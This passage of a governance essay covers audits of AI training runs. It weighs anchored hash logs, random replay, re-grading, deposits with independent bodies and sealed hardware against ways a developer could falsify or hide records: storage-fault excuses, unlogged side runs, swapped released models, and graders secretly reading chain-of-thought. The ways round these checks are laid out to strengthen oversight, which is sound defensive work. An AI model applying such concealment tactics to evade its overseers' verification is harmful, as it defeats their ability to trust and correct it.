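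The developer has easier options. It can claim that a storage fault destroyed the inputs from those ten days, which leaves the auditor with proof that the inputs existed but without the inputs. It could also have logged altered inputs each day in month two, before the anchor, but only if somebody knew about the exposure at the time and expected an audit.

Replaying random segments makes such a planned lie much harder if the auditor also re-grades inputs from the same segments. The engineers have to log a score beside each altered input. If they log the score that the graders gave after reading the reasoning, it will sometimes differ from the auditor's. If we again assume that graders disagree with themselves in 5% of cases and that the reasoning changed a tenth of the scores, about 14% of the scores for exposed episodes would differ from the auditor's. A few hundred re-gradings from an affected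 hour would be enough to distinguish this from the expected 5%. If the engineers instead log new scores from the altered inputs, the recorded rewards will no longer produce the recorded weights, and the replay should fail.

A random sample of 60 hours would include at least one of the 240 affected hours about 99.9% of the time. To pass both checks, the developer would have to train on the clean scores, in which case the graders' access would not have influenced the model through those scores. The people running the training, graders and logging software would all have to cooperate from month two. This argument depends on replay working for reinforcement learning at this scale, which nobody has shown. Re-grading would also miss an exposure in one episode out of 10,000.

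### Runs that the log leaves out

A developer can also leave the compromising run out of the log. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, studies a similar problem in models that keep updating their weights while customers use them. A firm has to halt such a model for review whenever it reports a significant change, so it has a reason to let the model keep learning without reporting the changes. Nagaraj proposes a hash chain in which each link covers the model's current weights and a hash of the data that produced them, and concludes that the model's independent reviewer (the validator) needs only the last hash to certify the whole history. As with any private chain, however, that hash can expose only changes to the record made after the validator received it.

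The chain also cannot show whether a firm has a second model besides the one it reports. Nagaraj compares this to a second, hidden set of books. The firm submits a faultless record of one model and serves its customers from another. A developer could likewise do two training runs, one with clean graders and one without, release the model from the second, and present the genuine record of the first as the released model's.

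The best remedy for such duplicates is an unbroken sequence of checkpoint hashes from the first step to the released weights, in a log that the developer named publicly before the run. An outsider also needs the hash of the released weights on the day of release. If the model is closed, these measures don't show whether the hashed weights are the ones used to answer customers' questions. Sealed hardware could solve most of this problem by signing each answer together with the hash of the weights that produced it.

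To guard against unlogged side runs, the developer can require every job to have a number in the anchored log before the cluster will start it, and an auditor can compare those numbers with the scheduler's list. Some segment of the main run would fail to replay if the developer had merged in weights from a side run, but the replay would succeed if the developer had only used the side run's outputs as training data. The data manifest should therefore list the hash of the model that wrote each synthetic dataset, and the auditor should ask for that model's record too. A side run on machines the auditor doesn't know about can still go undetected.

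Chip records held by a cloud company and power records held by a utility can corroborate the date and rough size of a declared run, but they do not show what a grader read. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts the amount and allocation of computing power among the facts that outsiders can verify now or soon.

### False entries and live overrides

An anchor preserves an entry whether or not it is true. The strongest remedy is to have a sealed program or independent relay hash each grader input and a colleague read a sample of the inputs, as described in earlier sections.

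In Nagaraj's analysis of sealed hardware, the guarantee fails if somebody alters an output after it leaves the sealed part of the chip, even if nobody can extract the signing key. Customers then receive the altered output although every signature is valid. A training record could fail in the same way if a sealed program signed a clean input and an ordinary program then added the reasoning before the grader read it. Running the grader inside the sealed part as well would prevent this, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip maker and check that all scores came from the sealed grader.

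A live override that the configuration file omits is usually an accident. Logging the resolved configuration catches a command-line override but not an edit inside the grader service. To cover such edits, developers could have the training program reject any score that arrives without a hash of the grader's full input. An engineer who wanted to bypass this check would have to change the training program, and the next logged code version would show the change. An urgent fix would still run for a few hours before anyone reviewed it.

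Some logging designs would save space by recording less, but they suit training badly. Nagaraj proposes logging a deployed model only when its behaviour has changed by a set amount. In a simulation of 500 steps, this produced no entries for a frozen model, 29 for a slowly learning one and 128 for a fast-learning one. Giving graders access to a model's reasoning might not change its answers for weeks, so such a log could have no entry for the day they got access.

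### Records from before the first anchor

The first anchor commits the developer to the log as it stands that day, including any history the developer wrote the evening before. A developer that starts anchoring in week three of a run can therefore present two invented weeks as genuine. To prevent this, the developer should register the run with the witness before it starts, and the witness should reply with a random number that the training software puts into its first entry. The number proves that the entry was written after registration, and the first daily anchor proves that it was written no later than that day.

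A tamper-evident log of a training run does not cover the history of the files the run starts from. The pretrained checkpoint, the task environments and the grader's weights may be months old, and their hashes show only that they existed on the first day of the run. If the earlier run that produced the checkpoint had a fault, the new log would start too late to record it. Developers will probably have to accept one generation of models whose origins they cannot prove, and should record which generation it is.

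### A second post-training run

Repeating post-training costs much less than repeating the whole run. Repeating 90 days of reinforcement learning on 10,000 chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs about $43 million. Continuing from a late checkpoint for nine days costs about $4 million. Developers can afford such repeats, since OpenAI repeated the training of one of its models just to check a measurement. A developer with no outside anchors could do a clean repeat in month six, date it to month two, and replace the released model without changing its name.

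Anchors prevent the false dates. But the developer could log the repeat openly as a routine update, replace the model, and then give an auditor who asks about "the model" the record of the new version. An auditor who can obtain the weights now in use can detect this by checking them against a hash of the original weights held by an outsider. Otherwise the auditor has to test the model's behaviour. Nagaraj suggests that the validator keep a secret set of inputs and the probabilities that the approved model gave for each answer. If the current model's probabilities differ by more than hardware noise explains, somebody has changed the model. The set has to be secret because the developer could otherwise train a replacement to give the expected answers.

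Nagaraj used 40 secret inputs to test a classifier with 24 parameters for extra training, and detected it at all five amounts tried. But Nagaraj proves that any such test with a detection threshold above zero will miss some small changes to the weights. The proof does not establish how large those changes can be in a real model. In the toy classifier, the test missed all 20 random changes of size 0.01 and detected all 20 of size 0.05. Nagaraj considered two other statistical tests for finding hidden changes in the record itself, but neither worked.

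Nagaraj therefore recommends regularly inspecting the weights directly, in addition to logging. If hidden changes can accumulate at a rate r and the validator will tolerate a total of e, the time between inspections should be at most e divided by r. With a rate of 1 unit a month and a tolerance of 3, inspections should happen at least every three months. The firm has the best information for estimating r and the least reason to share it. Unlike the self-adapting models in the paper, a released model normally has fixed weights, so comparing two hashes would be enough.

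### Accounts written on request

Under the European Code of Practice, a developer may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling its record of key safety decisions. Someone writing that record months later has to rely on whatever messages remain, and could deliberately leave out one that approved an override. The best remedy is to require every factual sentence in the record to cite a numbered entry in an anchored log. An auditor can then check the cited entries and search the same dates for entries the author left out.

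Decisions made in meetings or by phone will be missing from the log. Motives will also remain uncertain because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. A log might show that a manager approved an override on 9 February and that a test score rose on 11 February, but the auditor would still have to ask people whether the manager wanted to raise that score.

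### Who else could contradict the record

Inspectors of drug factories and brokers can often compare a company's record with a second source. The table shows which second sources exist.

| | Training run | Drug batch | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The developer's software and staff | Factory staff and machines | The broker |
| Who else holds one | Nobody for the run as a whole; cloud companies and suppliers hold fragments | Ingredient suppliers, for their deliveries | The other broker, the exchange, the clearing house and the Consolidated Audit Trail |
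| What physical check exists | Tests on the weights and kept checkpoints, which cannot show what graders read | Laboratory tests on reserve samples and on tablets from pharmacies | None on the trade itself, but a depository or bank can confirm the holdings |
| Who may inspect | The AI Office on request, and assessors whom the developer invites | FDA inspectors, in the United States without notice | The SEC, FINRA and outside auditors |

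Regulators could change the last row most quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start physically inspecting AI chips immediately if they had access to the data centres. They would learn little about graders from counting chips, but while on site they could also ask for the next hundred grader inputs.

### MIRI's deposit proposal

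An independent body could become the second holder that training runs lack. In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It lists some rules that an agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, might contain. One would require developers to send hashes of all checkpoints and their intermediate training data to at least one independent governing body. The hashes would not reveal the content. Another rule would require developers to keep chains of thought monitorable, so claims about graders could matter under such a treaty.

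In the month-nine example, this deposit would work like a daily anchor, except that the recipient could demand the data behind any hash, which a witness that only countersigns tree heads has no right to do. The rule as written covers checkpoints and training data, and a developer could argue that the text a grader read is neither. A version of the rule for this purpose should name grader inputs explicitly.

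The paper also describes how to enforce such rules. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables would hash the traffic, and the developer would keep the traffic itself and supply a list of what each stretch of hashes contains. The verifier would not trust this list without checking it. Later the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the developer would bring the matching data into an isolated computing environment in the developer's own facility. There, each side's computers would repeat the computation and release only a result in an agreed format.

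A developer that could not produce matching data would fail the challenge, which removes much of the benefit of claiming that a disk failed. But Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch alone is not enough to tell whether somebody cheated, a bit flipped or the checking software wrongly flagged an unusual case. The remedy is to test the system beforehand to identify common false alarms, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was an error or malicious. Cankaya leaves that procedure open, and it would probably be the hardest part to negotiate.

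The devices would sit where a group of machines connects to the rest of the network, because the links inside the group are too fast to monitor cheaply. If the model and its graders ran in the same group, the devices might miss the grader inputs needed to check claims about the graders. An agreement could require developers to run graders in a separate group, though this would be somewhat slower.

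Cankaya argues that a verifier does not need to catch every violation, because cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose getting caught costs €600 million, the highest fine in the earlier AI Act example. If the verifier replays 60 of 2,160 hours, a developer that alters one hour has a 2.8% chance of being caught and an expected cost of about €17 million. If it alters ten days, the expected cost is close to the full €600 million, assuming that replay exposes every altered hour. The developer also risks being caught in later audits, because the verifier can recheck the same hashes years afterwards with better software.

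The paper is a draft, and its author asks experts to point out errors. A domestic regulator could adopt the deposit without the network devices, since the deposit needs little more than a server that accepts and dates hashes.

### Cost

By the earlier estimates, hashes, daily anchors and stored grader inputs would cost at most a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. Replay would cost much more. Replaying 60 hours takes 2.8% of the run's computation, or about $1.2 million if the run costs $43 million. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Replaying 1% of the run's computation would cover 21 hours. If the records for 5% of hours were false, the auditor would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with 95% for 60 hours.

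Developers may object more strongly to delays. A launcher that blocks unregistered jobs will sometimes block an urgent, harmless one overnight. An emergency procedure, in which one person starts the job and a second reviews it the next day, would limit these delays. The auditor should then check how often staff use the procedure, because if they use it for a third of all jobs, they are no longer reserving it for emergencies.

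### Trade secrets

An outsider who holds only hashes cannot read a company's methods, provided each entry includes a random string to prevent guessing. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies publish a signed pointer to a log entry with a few harmless details, such as a model's version number, so that others can check the link without seeing the entry. A developer can hide how many checkpoints it saves by sending one root hash every day, whether or not anything happened.

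An auditor eventually has to see real data, though, and developers treat some of the most useful facts as secret. Because OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* could give only a rough guess that the graders' access to the chain of thought might have influenced scores for up to 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about the affected models, but said this depended on how a reader treats missing information. A reader might assume the undisclosed facts support the company, disregard claims without published evidence, or assume the company chose its evidence to persuade. Random challenges would mainly help the last kind of reader, because the company could no longer choose what to show.

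A secure computing environment could check, for example, whether the number of affected tokens was below a certain limit without revealing the total. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes running such computations in a data centre that both sides have verified. It estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Until then, auditors bound by confidentiality agreements are the practical alternative, and the developer usually decides what those agreements allow them to publish.

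### Privacy and deletion duties

Training records can contain personal data from web pages, conversations with users and the work of human raters. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep such data no longer than necessary and often gives people the right to have it erased, with an exception where another law requires the company to keep it. A developer that keeps logs voluntarily cannot rely on that exception, so a clear legal duty to retain them would simplify its legal position.

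A developer can erase text without altering an append-only log if the log contains only hashes. The developer deletes the text and the random string that was hashed with it, then adds an entry with the date and reason. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the text. However, a dishonest developer could cite privacy to delete the 80 million exposed inputs. An auditor should compare deletions with the requests behind them, and would notice if they were concentrated in ten days of month two. The developer could also delete at random across the whole run, which would leave the auditor a fair sample.

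Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to log metadata instead of raw text where possible and to redact personal details. Following this advice would remove the evidence for the claim that grader inputs contained no reasoning, since a log entry that reads "input contained no reasoning" only repeats the claim the auditor wants to check. As a compromise, a sealed program could compare each grader input with the model's reasoning when the input is sent and sign the result. The developer could then delete the text after a year, but from then on the auditor would have to trust the program.

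Detailed logs can also be used to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues want the log to record each time someone reads it, so that employees and auditors can see who has read it and question why.

### Staff who stop writing things down

People who know that an auditor will read their messages may talk instead of writing. In an antitrust ruling of August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants. A requirement to log every chat message could lead AI researchers to do the same, and the developer would lose records that it needs for its own investigations. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether audits change behaviour, which would be worth running before a regulator decides how much logging to require.

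The duty can avoid most of this problem by covering actions instead of conversations. If the launcher blocks graders from seeing reasoning until a named person signs an approval, the change cannot take effect without a record, even if staff discuss it only in person. Staff might still write "needed for debugging" as the reason every time, but an auditor can at least count those entries, ask the signers about a few, and compare how long each exception lasted with how long the debugging took.
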